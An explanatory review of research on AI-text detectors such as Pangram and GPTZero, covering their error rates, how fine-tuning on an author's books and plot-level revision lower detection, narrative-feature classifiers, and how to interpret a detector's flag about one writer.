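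Detectors make more errors on text of mixed authorship than on text by a single author because light editing resembles normal variation in human writing. Pangram tested version 3.0 of its detector on conference reviews from 2022, nearly all of which people must have written without AI. The detector wrongly labelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited and 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI. These are again the company's figures, but as with the admissions essays, milder labels were wrongly applied more often.

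Rewriting tools that disguise AI text can lower detection rates further, although Jabarian and Imas found that the effect varied greatly between detectors.

### New models and changing human prose

Pangram says that new models usually inherit much of their predecessors' style, which should make them detectable from the start. GPTZero's *AI Detection* makes a similar claim for its own detector. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) reports a large exception. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, the researchers had it rewrite scientific abstracts, and Pangram labelled only 34% of the results as AI or AI-assisted, though it was almost perfect on older models' abstracts.

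Pangram reported a detection rate of 99.5% for the same model at the time. Ren and colleagues suggest that differences in length, prompts or the kind of text could explain the gap. But in May 2026 the company acknowledged that its detector had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. It released version 3.3 to correct this, and said detection had improved threefold for GPT-5.5 Pro and more than fourfold for Claude Opus 4.7. Ren and colleagues confirmed that detection of GPT-5.4 rose substantially after the update.

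A detector can therefore miss many texts for weeks or months after a new model's release and then recover. GPTZero argues that published tests often mean little because they omit the detector's version. That complaint is fair, and the language model's version matters just as much.

Human writing changes too, which is harder to correct for. Pangram's human training texts date from 2021 or earlier because later text may contain AI writing. To test how aging training data affects a detector, Ren and colleagues trained a small neural detector on abstracts from 2010 and ran it on sentences from later years, all from before ChatGPT. Its false positive rate rose from 14% for 2010 to 27% for 2020. They found the same weakness in the method that Liang and colleagues used to estimate the share of AI text in peer reviews. Trained on 2010 abstracts, it attributed 2.3% of human sentences from 2010 to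 AI, and 15.1% of those from 2020.

Single sentences are much harder to classify than whole essays, so these rates do not apply to commercial detectors in normal use. Ren and colleagues reduced the problem of outdated human examples by also training a detector on unlabelled texts from the year it had to judge. On abstracts from 2023 and 2025, Pangram's estimate of AI use was close to that of this more robust method, so outdated examples do not yet seem to have distorted Pangram's results much. Companies may eventually have to pay people to write new examples under supervision.

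### Imitating a named author

Most of these tests use AI text from simple prompts. In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, also tested detectors on text in the style of particular authors. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in the same style. Each model then wrote about the same topic from a basic prompt without samples, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog".

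The detectors were Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero's model of 11 May 2026 and Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2, all at their default settings. The table shows the number of errors.

| Text and error | Detector | Blogs | Fiction | Science | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, flagged as AI | Pangram | 0 of 165 | 0 of 165 | 0 of 165 | 0% |
| | GPTZero | 0 of 165 | 0 of 165 | 0 of 165 | 0% |
| | Originality.ai | 2 of 165 | 16 of 165 | 1 of 165 | 4% |
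| AI with a basic prompt, missed | Pangram | 0 of 99 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 99 | 0% |
| | GPTZero | 0 of 99 | 1 of 99 | 1 of 99 | 1% |
| | Originality.ai | 0 of 99 | 1 of 99 | 0 of 99 | 0.3% |
| AI imitating an author, missed | Pangram | 4 of 99 | 1 of 99 | 25 of 99 | 10% |
| | GPTZero | 6 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 11% |
| | Originality.ai | 19 of 99 | 5 of 99 | 29 of 99 | 18% |

The detectors almost never missed text written from basic prompts, but they missed a substantial number of passages in which a model imitated an author, most of them scientific. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, but only 4 of Claude's 33. Science was the hardest kind of text to detect, perhaps because scientific prose resembles chatbots' usual style.

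Epoch AI counted a "mixed" label on an AI passage as a miss because a model had written the whole passage. If it had counted "mixed" as a detection, Pangram would have missed 6% of the imitations instead of 10%, and GPTZero 9% instead of 11%. The human passages include five from each author, so they are less informative than the same number of passages by different authors would be. If a detector consistently misjudged one writer in a hundred, a sample of 99 authors could easily include no such writer.

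Fiction was the easiest kind of imitation to detect. Pangram missed one of 99 stories, even though each model's prompt included five samples of the author's prose to imitate. The models were not fine-tuned on the samples.

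## Fine-tuning on an author's books and the fall in detection

Detectors catch nearly all stories in which a prompted model imitates an author, but they can miss nearly all stories by a model fine-tuned on that author's books. The main evidence comes from a study about copyright, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). Under US law, copying a work without permission is harder to defend if it damages the market for that work. The researchers therefore tested whether models can imitate well-known authors better than skilled people can, and whether detectors would flag the imitations.

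### Fifty authors and three kinds of imitation

The researchers chose 50 authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. For each author, three of the writers each wrote a passage of up to 450 words in the author's style. Their instructions contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real passage by the author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and each wrote one passage per author. This produced 150 passages by people and 150 by prompted models.

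For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books, leaving out the passage it would have to imitate. Each copy wrote one passage. If it repeated phrases from the original or left out part of the summary, the researchers had it try again. They also had the ordinary GPT-4o correct grammar and inconsistencies, so the results are for lightly edited passages.

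Readers then compared two passages in the style of the same author, one written by a human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. The 28 MFA writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates recruited online served as general readers. In one task, they chose the better-written passage. In another, they also saw the original and chose the passage closer to its style. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage and the odds ratio for each comparison. An odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured AI.

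| Readers and question | Prompted models: AI chosen | Odds ratio | Fine-tuned GPT-4o: AI chosen | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 29% | 0.16 | 74% | 8.16 |
| Experts, quality | 27% | 0.13 | 58% | 1.87 |
| General readers, style | 51% | 1.06 | 80% | 16.65 |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 1.82 | 70% | 5.42 |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages because the researchers divided the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. When a reader chooses between two passages, these odds are inverses of each other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. Experts who choose AI 58% of the time favour it by about 1.37 to 1, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.88.

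The experts still went from clearly preferring the human writing to modestly preferring the fine-tuned model's. The 95% confidence interval for the 58% runs from 52% to 64%. It accounts for each reader judging many pairs, but not for all the judgements concerning the same 30 AI passages, so the true uncertainty is larger. General readers hardly agreed with each other (kappa between 0.08 and 0.26), while the experts agreed more (0.41 to 0.67).

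In the companion paper *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report different percentages: experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases with prompting and the AI passage in 62% after fine-tuning. These figures correspond to 124 of 150 pairs and 56 of 90, so they probably count each pair once, by the majority of its three expert readers.

### What the detectors flagged

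Chakrabarty and colleagues ran Pangram and GPTZero on all 330 passages and counted a score of at least 0.9 as a flag.

| Writer | Passages | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted models | 150 | 97% | 91% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 30 | 3% | 0% |

With only 30 fine-tuned passages, 3% means one flagged passage. One flag in 30 is consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 17%, and no flags with a rate of up to about 12%. Even those rates would be far below the rates for prompted models.

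Differences other than fine-tuning between the two AI groups cannot explain the drop. The prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors, but Pangram missed at most five of the 150. Even if GPT-4o had written all five, Pangram would still have caught 45 of its 50 passages.

The researchers chose a strict threshold after looking at the scores. It protected the human writers, but a fine-tuned passage that scored 0.8 would count as missed. A lower threshold might have caught more of these passages, but perhaps also flagged some human writing.

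Fine-tuning a model and generating enough text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author. This figure excludes the work of turning the text into a coherent book, but the price alone would stop few people from using the method.

### Why detection fell

Pangram describes AI detection as a form of author identification. On this view, a chatbot is a single author whose choices reflect the need to give clear and helpful answers. Fine-tuning on a novelist's books trains the model to predict the novelist's words, so the habits in the books replace those that post-training added.

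Imitations of a scene from Han Kang's *The White Book*, in which a woman gives birth alone in winter, show the difference. The prompted Gemini described her face as "a grotesque map of motherhood". The fine-tuned GPT-4o began with her preparations and wrote, "She filled the biggest rice bowl with water". GPT-4o's sentence has no metaphor and names an ordinary object, so it contains little that would mark it as a chatbot's writing to a detector.

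Experts noticed similar differences in a passage modelled on Tony Tulathimutte, about a man who comes out to everyone he knows by email. All three readers preferred an MFA writer's version to the prompted GPT-4o's, which compared the following weeks to "an overcooked spaghetti noodle". Three readers then compared the same human version with the fine-tuned model's, and all preferred the model's for its distinctive narrative voice. But when all readers judged style, Tulathimutte was the only one of the 30 authors for whom they usually chose the human imitations over the fine-tuned model's.

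To measure one habit directly, Chakrabarty and colleagues calculated each passage's cliché density:

cliché density = words in clichés ÷ all words × 100

A 400-word passage with 20 words in clichés has a density of 5. Claude listed possible clichés, two of the researchers checked the list separately, and a phrase counted only if both accepted it.

They used this measure to study why experts disliked passages with high Pangram scores. In the comparisons with prompted models, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between a passage's Pangram score and the experts' choices. Adding two other features of style raised this to 25.4%, so most of the link had other causes even before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for 1.3% of the link, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

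These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. Pangram scored nearly all human passages close to 0 and nearly all prompted AI passages close to 1, so its score almost amounted to a label for human or AI authorship. In the study's model, raising the score from 0 to 1 divided the odds that experts would choose a passage for its style by about 6.4. The odds ratio of 0.16 in the first table expresses the same preference, since 1 ÷ 0.157 is also about 6.4. The apparent penalty for being detectable is therefore largely the experts' preference for human writing, measured again. After fine-tuning, only one AI passage scored above 0.9, which left little variation for clichés to explain.

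The result is consistent with fine-tuning removing clichés, and the sample passages support this. But the analysis explains only readers' choices, so it can't establish how much the loss of clichés contributed to the fall in detection from 97% to 3%. Fine-tuning probably changed many other habits too, since detectors also rarely flag base models.

### Why prompting works less well

Pangram identified almost all of the prompted models' passages as AI-generated, even though the models had 20 samples of each author's prose and a description of the style. The stylistic habits from post-training remain in the weights regardless of the prompt.

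In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) found similar limits with ordinary writers. They selected 100 people whose Amazon reviews were consistent in style and asked six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus, to imitate them. Each request included one sample of the person's writing, and some also included instructions on which features of style to copy.

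The researchers measured similarity with a program trained to recognise authors. The cosine distance between two reviews averaged 0.20 when the same person wrote both and 0.37 when different people did. An imitation counted as successful if its distance from the target's writing was below about 0.26. Most models rarely met this threshold, and their texts formed groups largely separate from those of the people they were imitating.

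Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best at imitation, but Gupta and Ishihara found that it had copied many sentences and phrases from the samples, far more than people reuse from their own reviews. A high imitation score can therefore reflect copying instead of a learned style, and this may also be true of fine-tuned models.

### Fine-tuned tweets

Detection also falls when models are fine-tuned on tweets instead of books. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) studied 11,000 human tweets about controversial subjects such as Brexit and abortion, all written before March 2022. They had chat models write new tweets with the same topics and opinions, then fine-tuned the models on unrelated tweets and repeated the test. The table shows how accurately three kinds of judge could tell GPT-4o's tweets from human ones, where guessing gives 50%.

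| Judge | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Classifier trained on the same model's tweets | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

GPTZero was accurate on the ordinary model's tweets, so the shortness of tweets, which makes them hard to judge, cannot alone explain the drop. GPTZero also fell to about 50% on fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o mini and two Llama models, so the problem is not specific to GPT-4o or to literary prose.

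Dawkins and colleagues also measured how the style changed. Their scale runs from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that every AI tweet contained more of a feature than every human tweet, and 0 means no overall difference. For GPT-4o, fine-tuning reduced the score for emojis from 0.92 to 0.05, for length from 0.60 to 0.08 and for contractions from 0.39 to −0.02. The score for hashtags fell from 0.26 to −0.29, which means the fine-tuned model tended to use fewer hashtags than people did. One possible reason is that the model learned from tweets on random topics, which may contain fewer hashtags than political ones. Fine-tuning teaches a model the style of its training text, which can differ from the style it has to imitate.

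The second row of the table shows that the fine-tuned model's tweets still differed from human ones. A classifier could learn some of the differences, but only from suitable examples. Its accuracy on the fine-tuned model's tweets was 50.5% when it was trained on tweets from the ordinary GPT-4o, and 69.4% when it was trained on tweets from another GPT-4o that had been fine-tuned on fewer tweets from the same collection.

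The researchers conclude that detection is not feasible without the exact model that wrote the text. Their results support this more strongly for small Llama models than for GPT-4o, where examples from the closely related model were almost as useful as examples from the model that wrote the text. Developers could therefore improve a detector somewhat by fine-tuning models themselves and adding the output to its training data. But an accuracy of around 70% would still be far too low to justify accusing anyone.

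### A limit on every possible detector

No program could detect AI text if it had exactly the same distribution as human text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) shows how detection performance depends on the difference between the two distributions, measured by total variation distance (TV). TV is the highest value of detection rate minus false positive rate that any rule for flagging texts can achieve. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

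This sets a ceiling on the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate. If a detector's false positive rate is x, its detection rate can be at most x + TV, and never more than 1. The ceiling rises in a straight line from TV to 1 and then stays level. The area under the sloping part is (1 − TV)(1 + TV) ÷ 2, and the area under the level part is TV. Adding them gives the limit on AUROC:

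AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, even the best possible detector could catch at most 21% of AI texts.

Nobody knows the TV of fine-tuned text, so the formula does not show that such text has reached this limit. A real detector's results can only set a lower bound on TV. Pangram's 3% detection rate, with no false positives, suggests a TV of at least about 0.03, but a better detector might reveal a much larger difference. On the tweets, for example, GPTZero's accuracy of 49.4% shows no difference, but the specially trained classifier was 71.6% accurate on equal numbers of human and AI tweets. Its detection rate therefore exceeded its false positive rate by 2 × 0.716 − 1, so TV must be about 0.43 or more.

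In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues reply that a small difference is enough if a detector has more text to examine. The limit applies to one text of a given length. The total variation distance (TV) is larger for a longer text, or for several texts by the same writer, as long as the two distributions are not identical.

Suppose 60% of AI passages and 40% of human passages contain some feature. A detector examines a collection of passages that all come from the same writer, and flags it if more than half contain the feature. If the passages are independent, the results are:

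| Passages in the collection | AI collections flagged | Human collections flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A detector that cannot recognise a 450-word excerpt written by a fine-tuned model might still recognise a whole novel written by it, because a novel of 100,000 words contains more than 200 passages of that length.

In practice, the gain is smaller. Passages from one novel share characters and subjects, so they are not independent. Detection also requires identifying which features differ, which is difficult if the fine-tuned model is private. Finally, the detector has to combine evidence from the whole text. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that divides texts longer than 1,024 tokens into windows, scores each one and uses the scores to find where AI passages begin and end. This is useful for locating a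 chatbot's paragraph in a human essay, but it is not designed to recognise an AI-generated novel in which every window looks only slightly unusual.

### Whether copying explains the result

A model could also evade detection by reproducing sentences that the author wrote. Fine-tuning can make this much more likely, according to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* by Liu, Mireshghallah, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into passages. They then gave the models summaries from 81 copyrighted books left out of the fine-tuning, and looked for runs of at least five words that matched the books.

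The ordinary GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.4% of a book's words in such runs, none longer than 26 words. The fine-tuned models reproduced as much as 85% to 90% of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone made models reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors. The books must therefore have been in the models' earlier training data, and fine-tuning made the stored text accessible. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little of this effect.

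Liu and colleagues generated 100 versions from each summary and counted a word as reproduced if any version contained it in a matching run, so the largest figures do not describe a typical passage. If each version copied a random 2% of a passage, 100 versions would together cover 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Models copy some parts repeatedly, so this calculation does not give their true rate, but it shows that a little copying in each version can produce a high total. When the fine-tuning and test books were by the same author, as in the detection study, the average coverage was 35%. Of the reproduced words, 89.8% were in runs of five to nine words, and 1.7% were in runs of 50 or more.

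Chakrabarty and colleagues measured the overlap between the passages that the detectors examined and all the author's books. It ranged from 0% to 10.2% of the words, with a median of 3.6%. Some of the overlap came from the summaries. For example, the imitation of Colson Whitehead shares the phrase "murder, theft, and cruelty" with the original, but so does one of the human imitations.

For five authors, including George Saunders and Ben Lerner, the overlap was zero. Pangram flagged only one of the 30 passages, so it must have missed at least four of these five, and GPTZero missed all of them. Copying phrases is therefore not necessary to escape detection and is unlikely to be the main reason for the result, though it may have made a few passages look slightly more human.

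A detector can still flag a text that borrows phrases from existing books. The research institute Ai2 describes a comparison by Chakrabarty's group of Amazon's top-selling self-published books. Rare expressions from existing books were 4.4 percentage points more common in the books where a detector had found substantial AI text than in those where it had not.

Recall and low detectability may instead have a common cause. Liu and colleagues found that the base model of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced up to 92% of a book. After post-training, it reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%, and after subsequent fine-tuning, between 49.7% and 80.3%. Fine-tuning thus reversed much of post-training's effect on recall. If it also reverses post-training's effect on style, a model fine-tuned on one author might become harder to detect when it writes in other styles too. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test this,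 because each of their fine-tuned models imitated only the author it was fine-tuned on.

### Later detectors

The 3% detection rate comes from tests of the versions of Pangram and GPTZero available in 2025, and both companies have since updated their detectors. Emi and colleagues say that Pangram 3.1, from January 2026, is significantly better at detecting AI creative writing. In the company's own test, it missed 0.20% of 41,940 AI creative texts, but the published results have no separate category for fine-tuned models. In 2025, Pangram caught 97% of prompted literary passages while missing almost all the fine-tuned ones, so a high detection rate for AI fiction in general does not show that the detector now catches text from fine-tuned models.

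General chat models have also become good detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones, with no special training for the task. Such models could also be tested on fine-tuned text, but again, a good overall result doesn't show how well they would detect it.

*PhantomHunter* (2025) proposes a detector for text from unknown fine-tuned models. The detector records the probability that several base models assign to each token and looks for traits that a fine-tuned model shares with the family it came from. This may be harder when the original model is closed. When Dawkins and colleagues applied a simpler probability test, using open models as substitutes, it hardly distinguished the fine-tuned GPT-4o's tweets from human ones. Its best AUROC was 0.53 for the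 version with the most fine-tuning.

Training a detector on fine-tuned imitations could also make it flag the imitated authors' own writing. The more closely an imitation matches Margaret Atwood's prose, the more likely a detector that learns to flag it will also flag her real work. To limit this, developers would have to include some of her writing among the human examples and check the false positive rate on her other books. They could do this for famous novelists, but not for every writer whose work someone might use to fine-tune a model.

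The experiment also gave the models little chance to show habits other than wording. Each passage was at most 450 words and followed a detailed summary of a scene the real author had invented. The models did not have to invent a plot or characters, or decide how a story should end.

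## What can still be detected in fiction when style is set aside

The author of a story decides who tells it, in what order the events appear, how many plots there are and whether the ending resolves anything. *StoryScope* tested whether such decisions, which it calls narrative features, can distinguish human fiction from AI fiction without evidence from style. Jenna Russell, the study's first author and an intern at Pangram, says in 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* that the long-term aim is to "separate human ideas from AI-generated ideas".

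### From stories to 304 questions

The researchers took 10,272 published short stories from Books3, a collection of pirated e-books. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each story and wrote a prompt of up to 120 words that conveyed its theme and mood and named a character or place. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5) then each wrote a story from every prompt, with a target length. The models refused 24 times, which left 61,608 stories including the originals, with an average of about 4,750 words.

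The analysis had five steps:

1. GPT-5.1 turned stories into templates, which are forms with fields for characters, events, causes, setting and so on. A template records what happens but leaves out most of the wording.
2. For 100 of the prompts, GPT-5.1 compared the six templates and noted how the stories differed.
3. From these notes, it proposed questions with fixed answers, such as whether the narrator addresses the reader. The researchers merged near-duplicates, which reduced 408 questions to 304.
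4. Gemini 3 Flash read the full text of every story and answered the questions.
5. A classifier made of boosted trees learned to tell human and AI stories apart from the answers.

Of the 304 questions, 39 are about style, such as the rhythm of sentences. The researchers removed these and eight others that seemed to depend on style, leaving 257 narrative features.

### Plot compared with wording

The table shows the results for about 8,300 stories that were not used to train the classifier. The study doesn't report the two error rates directly, but they can be calculated from its other published scores.

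| Questions used | Macro-F1 | Human stories labelled AI | AI stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 257 narrative features | 93.2% | 11% | 2% |
| 39 style features | 85.8% | 20% | 6% |
| All 304 | 96.0% | 8% | 1% |

Narrative features clearly contain a lot of information about who wrote a story, but a classifier that wrongly flags one human story in nine is far too unreliable to use against a writer. Its macro-F1 makes the classifier look more reliable than it is, partly because it rarely misses an AI story.

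Classifiers that used the text itself scored much higher. One based on TF-IDF values for 5,000 words and word pairs scored 99.7%. ModernBERT, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, scored 99.9%, although it processed at most the first 512 tokens of each story.

Wording is stronger evidence than plot because any sentence may contain a word or construction that a model uses unusually often, and these small differences in frequency add up over thousands of words, as they did in the *Federalist* papers. A question about the plot, such as how the story ends, has only one answer per story, and many human and AI stories share it. The text classifiers were also trained on stories by the same five models, and nobody had tried to disguise the style.

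Without such training, the text was much less useful. Binoculars, a ready-made test of how predictable a text is to language models, scored only 55.9% at its default settings. A classifier given only each story's length got the same score.

### What the models do differently

The table shows some of the features that separated the stories most reliably.

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
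| The narrator comments on the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Emotions appear mainly through the body | 81% | 38% |
| The narrator mainly names emotions | 8% | 29% |
| The main character's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| The main character's choices are morally ambiguous | 38% | 59% |
| The story refers to other works by name | 24% | 47% |

A typical AI story about a widower might describe the tightness in his throat, follow a single plot and end with the narrator explaining what he has learned about grief. A human author is more likely to write that he was lonely, add a second plot about his daughter and leave the reader to connect the two. Human stories also jump around in time slightly more, scoring 2.4 on a five-point scale compared with 2.1 for AI stories.

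*StoryScope* also reports that 28% of human stories and 7% of AI stories address the reader directly. Its appendix shows that these figures are actually average scores of 0.28 and 0.07 on a three-step scale of never, occasionally and frequently. If the steps count as 0, 1 and 2, then 14% to 28% of human stories address the reader at least occasionally, compared with 3.5% to 7% of AI stories, which is still a large difference.

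None of these features is strong evidence alone, since about half of human narrators also comment on the theme. If the first three features in the table were independent, 49% of AI stories and 11% of human ones would have all three, which gives odds of just over 4 to 1. The true odds are probably lower because the features tend to occur together. This overlap also means the classifier doesn't depend on any one aspect of storytelling. Removing all the questions about characters, the most useful group, lowered its score by only 1.2 points.

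The models were harder to tell from each other than from people. When the classifier had to choose between all six sources, its macro-F1 was 68.4%. Claude was the easiest of the five models to identify, partly because the events in its stories escalated less than those from any other source. Gossip played an important part in 64% of GPT's stories, compared with 44% to 55% of those from the other sources.

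Human stories tended to have rarer combinations of features. In 57.8% of cases, the human story was the most unusual of the six from the same prompt, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. But among the rarest 1% of the test stories, people wrote 42 and models wrote 41, so an unusual plot doesn't prove that a person wrote the story.

### Famous authors and short prompts

*StoryScope*'s comparison may exaggerate the difference between human and AI fiction. Many of the human stories came from popular anthologies, and 404 Media found Stephen King, Joyce Carol Oates and Harlan Ellison among the authors. Editors had chosen these stories as some of the best of their kind, whereas the models' stories were first attempts. Beginners, like models, may explain the moral and keep to one plot, so the classifier could wrongly flag their work more often than King's, but *StoryScope* did not test amateur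 fiction. Its human sample also includes nineteenth-century writers such as Poe and Dickens, from a time when narrators often spoke to the reader.

The prompts could have caused some of the differences too. One asks for a story about a bone expert whose work with the police ends up "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". A model given the theme in those words may well repeat it. A prompt of 120 words also has little room for subplots. The human author had no such prompt and knew everything the summary leaves out.

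Different models' stories in *StoryScope* are similar partly because the models were given the same prompts, though other causes, such as shared narrative preferences, may also contribute. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) compared 51,240 of the AI stories using 213 of *StoryScope*'s features. Stories by two models differed about 41% less when they came from the same prompt than when they came from similar but different prompts.

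### How far to trust the answers

All these figures depend on Gemini's answers, which it based on the full text. The templates kept wording out of the analysis only while GPT-5.1 was looking for questions, so prose that sounds like a chatbot's could have influenced Gemini's judgement of, for example, how much a story moralises. Some of the narrative features are also close to style. Changing "her chest tightened" to "she was afraid" takes a few seconds and doesn't change the plot, but enough such changes would alter the answer about how the story conveys emotion.

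To check Gemini's answers, the researchers asked it the same questions five times. Its answers were consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90, where 1 means perfect agreement. They also had two people each answer 240 questions about 12 stories. On average, the two people agreed with Gemini more (a kappa of 0.84) than with each other (0.74). This is encouraging, but 12 stories are a tiny sample of 61,608.

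Sedaghat Payam found much less agreement after answering 14 of the questions again for 200 AI stories. The new answers matched Gemini's in 85.5% of stories on whether the narrator uses the first or third person and in 79.5% on whether there is a single climax, but in only 34.5% on how fully the ending resolves the story and 29% on how explicitly it connects causes and effects. The last two questions are answered on a scale, so many of the mismatches may be small. Sedaghat Payam was also the only annotator and started from labels an AI had suggested, so the disagreement does not establish that Gemini was wrong.

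Such disagreements matter more for describing AI fiction than for detecting it. If Gemini misjudges endings consistently, its answers can still help a classifier separate human and AI stories. But the claim that 77% of AI stories have a narrator who comments on the theme is true only if Gemini can recognise such comments.

### Whether plot is harder to disguise

*StoryScope* argues that narrative features should remain useful longer than stylistic ones. New models can drop a habit such as the em dash, and an editor can remove clichés line by line, but changing how a story unfolds means rewriting much of it.

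To test whether a narrative classifier still works after stylistic edits, researchers had Gemini edit 278 of its own stories. Gemini looked for seven kinds of fault typical of AI prose, including clichés, overwritten passages and needless explanation, and rewrote the affected phrases with the help of 25 examples from professional writers. The classifier's macro-F1 fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

The small drop is expected, since the editing left the plot alone. It also suggests that Gemini's answers do not depend heavily on the removed clichés. However, the researchers did not report how well the style features or the text classifiers did on the edited stories, so the test can't show that plot survives editing better than wording does.

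*SlopShape* (Madler, 2026), a later study, made the comparison in a different genre, applying the method to 2,250 company blog posts from before ChatGPT and 11,250 versions by the same five models. Structural features, such as whether a post announces its argument in advance and repeats it at the end, gave a macro-F1 of 97.0%, which fell to 96.1% after each model had reworded its own posts. The score for style features fell by a similar amount, from 88.1% to 87.1%. The rewording replaced most of the longer word sequences but hardly affected either score, so the test was too weak to show which kind of evidence lasts longer.

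Madler, who runs a company that sells a related product, also points out that the blog experiment shares a weakness with *StoryScope*, because the models again worked from a summary that left out much of what the human author knew. The result is good evidence that the method works on other kinds of text, but it does not remove the doubts about the prompts.

A person can also ask a model to disguise a plot by rewriting it. *CraftAlign* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scores stories on *StoryScope*'s 304 features and advises a model on how to revise the whole story. In a test on 50 AI stories with three editing models, an average of 47% counted as human by the program's own score after revision with this advice, compared with 19% after only a general request to make the story more human.

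The 47% is probably too high, because the same program chose the advice and scored the revisions, and some of its features concern style. Readers were harder to convince. Eight people saw five versions of each of 20 stories and picked the two that seemed most human. They picked the human original 74% of the time, the version revised with advice 46% and the unrevised AI story 24%. Changing a plot convincingly is evidently still difficult, though a person can now try it with little work.

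It is also too early to say whether narrative features will still distinguish AI-generated fiction as models change. *StoryScope* and *SlopShape* used the same five models from one generation, and a developer could train its next model to write subplots, just as OpenAI reduced its models' use of em dashes.

### Fine-tuned models, shared authorship and excerpts

*StoryScope* did not test fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on an author's books can remove much of a chatbot's style, and it might also teach the model plotting choices, such as when to use a flashback or leave an ending open. Or it might change the sentences but leave the model's tidy plots intact, in which case narrative features could detect a novel whose prose looks human.

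Stories that a person plans and a model writes are another gap. If a novelist supplies a detailed outline with three subplots and an ambiguous ending, the narrative features should look human even though a model wrote every sentence. A classifier based on wording would probably flag the same story as AI-generated. Both results could be correct, since one concerns the ideas and the other the prose. *Frontier models need only one text* asks models separately who had a text's ideas and who wrote its prose, and allows "both" as an answer to each question.

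Narrative features are also of little use for short excerpts. Three quarters of the human stories in *StoryScope* were longer than 2,900 words. In the test where fine-tuning cut detection from 97% to 3%, the literary passages had at most 450 words. A passage that short rarely has room for a subplot and usually stops before the story ends.

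## What a detector's flag proves about one writer

Publishers, teachers and readers use detectors to judge particular people, many of whom insist they wrote every word themselves. Anyone judging a writer this way needs to know how likely it is that a person wrote a flagged text. The false positive rate is instead the probability that the detector flags a text a person wrote. Calculating the first probability from the second requires the prevalence, which is the share of AI texts among all those the detector checks.

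### From an error rate to the chance of a mistake

Suppose a publisher runs 1,000 manuscripts through a detector that catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If models wrote 100 of the manuscripts, the detector flags 90 of those and 9 of the 900 human ones, so 9 of the 99 flags are wrong. If models wrote only 10, it flags 9 of those and about 10 of the 990 human ones, so about half the flags are wrong. The table shows three more cases.

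| AI manuscripts | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 52% |
| 100 | 3% | 1% | 3 | 9 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.01% | 3 | 0.09 | 3% |

The 3% is Pangram's detection rate in the fine-tuning study, so those rows assume that all the AI manuscripts came from models fine-tuned on an author's books. With a false positive rate of 1%, 9 of the 12 flags are wrong. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.01% makes the few remaining flags trustworthy, but the detector still misses 97 of the 100 AI manuscripts.

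The same calculation works with odds:

odds that a flagged text is AI = odds before the check × detection rate ÷ false positive rate

In the second row, the odds before the check are 1 to 99, and the flag multiplies them by 90, making them almost even. In the fourth row, the flag multiplies the same odds by 9,000, making them about 91 to 1.

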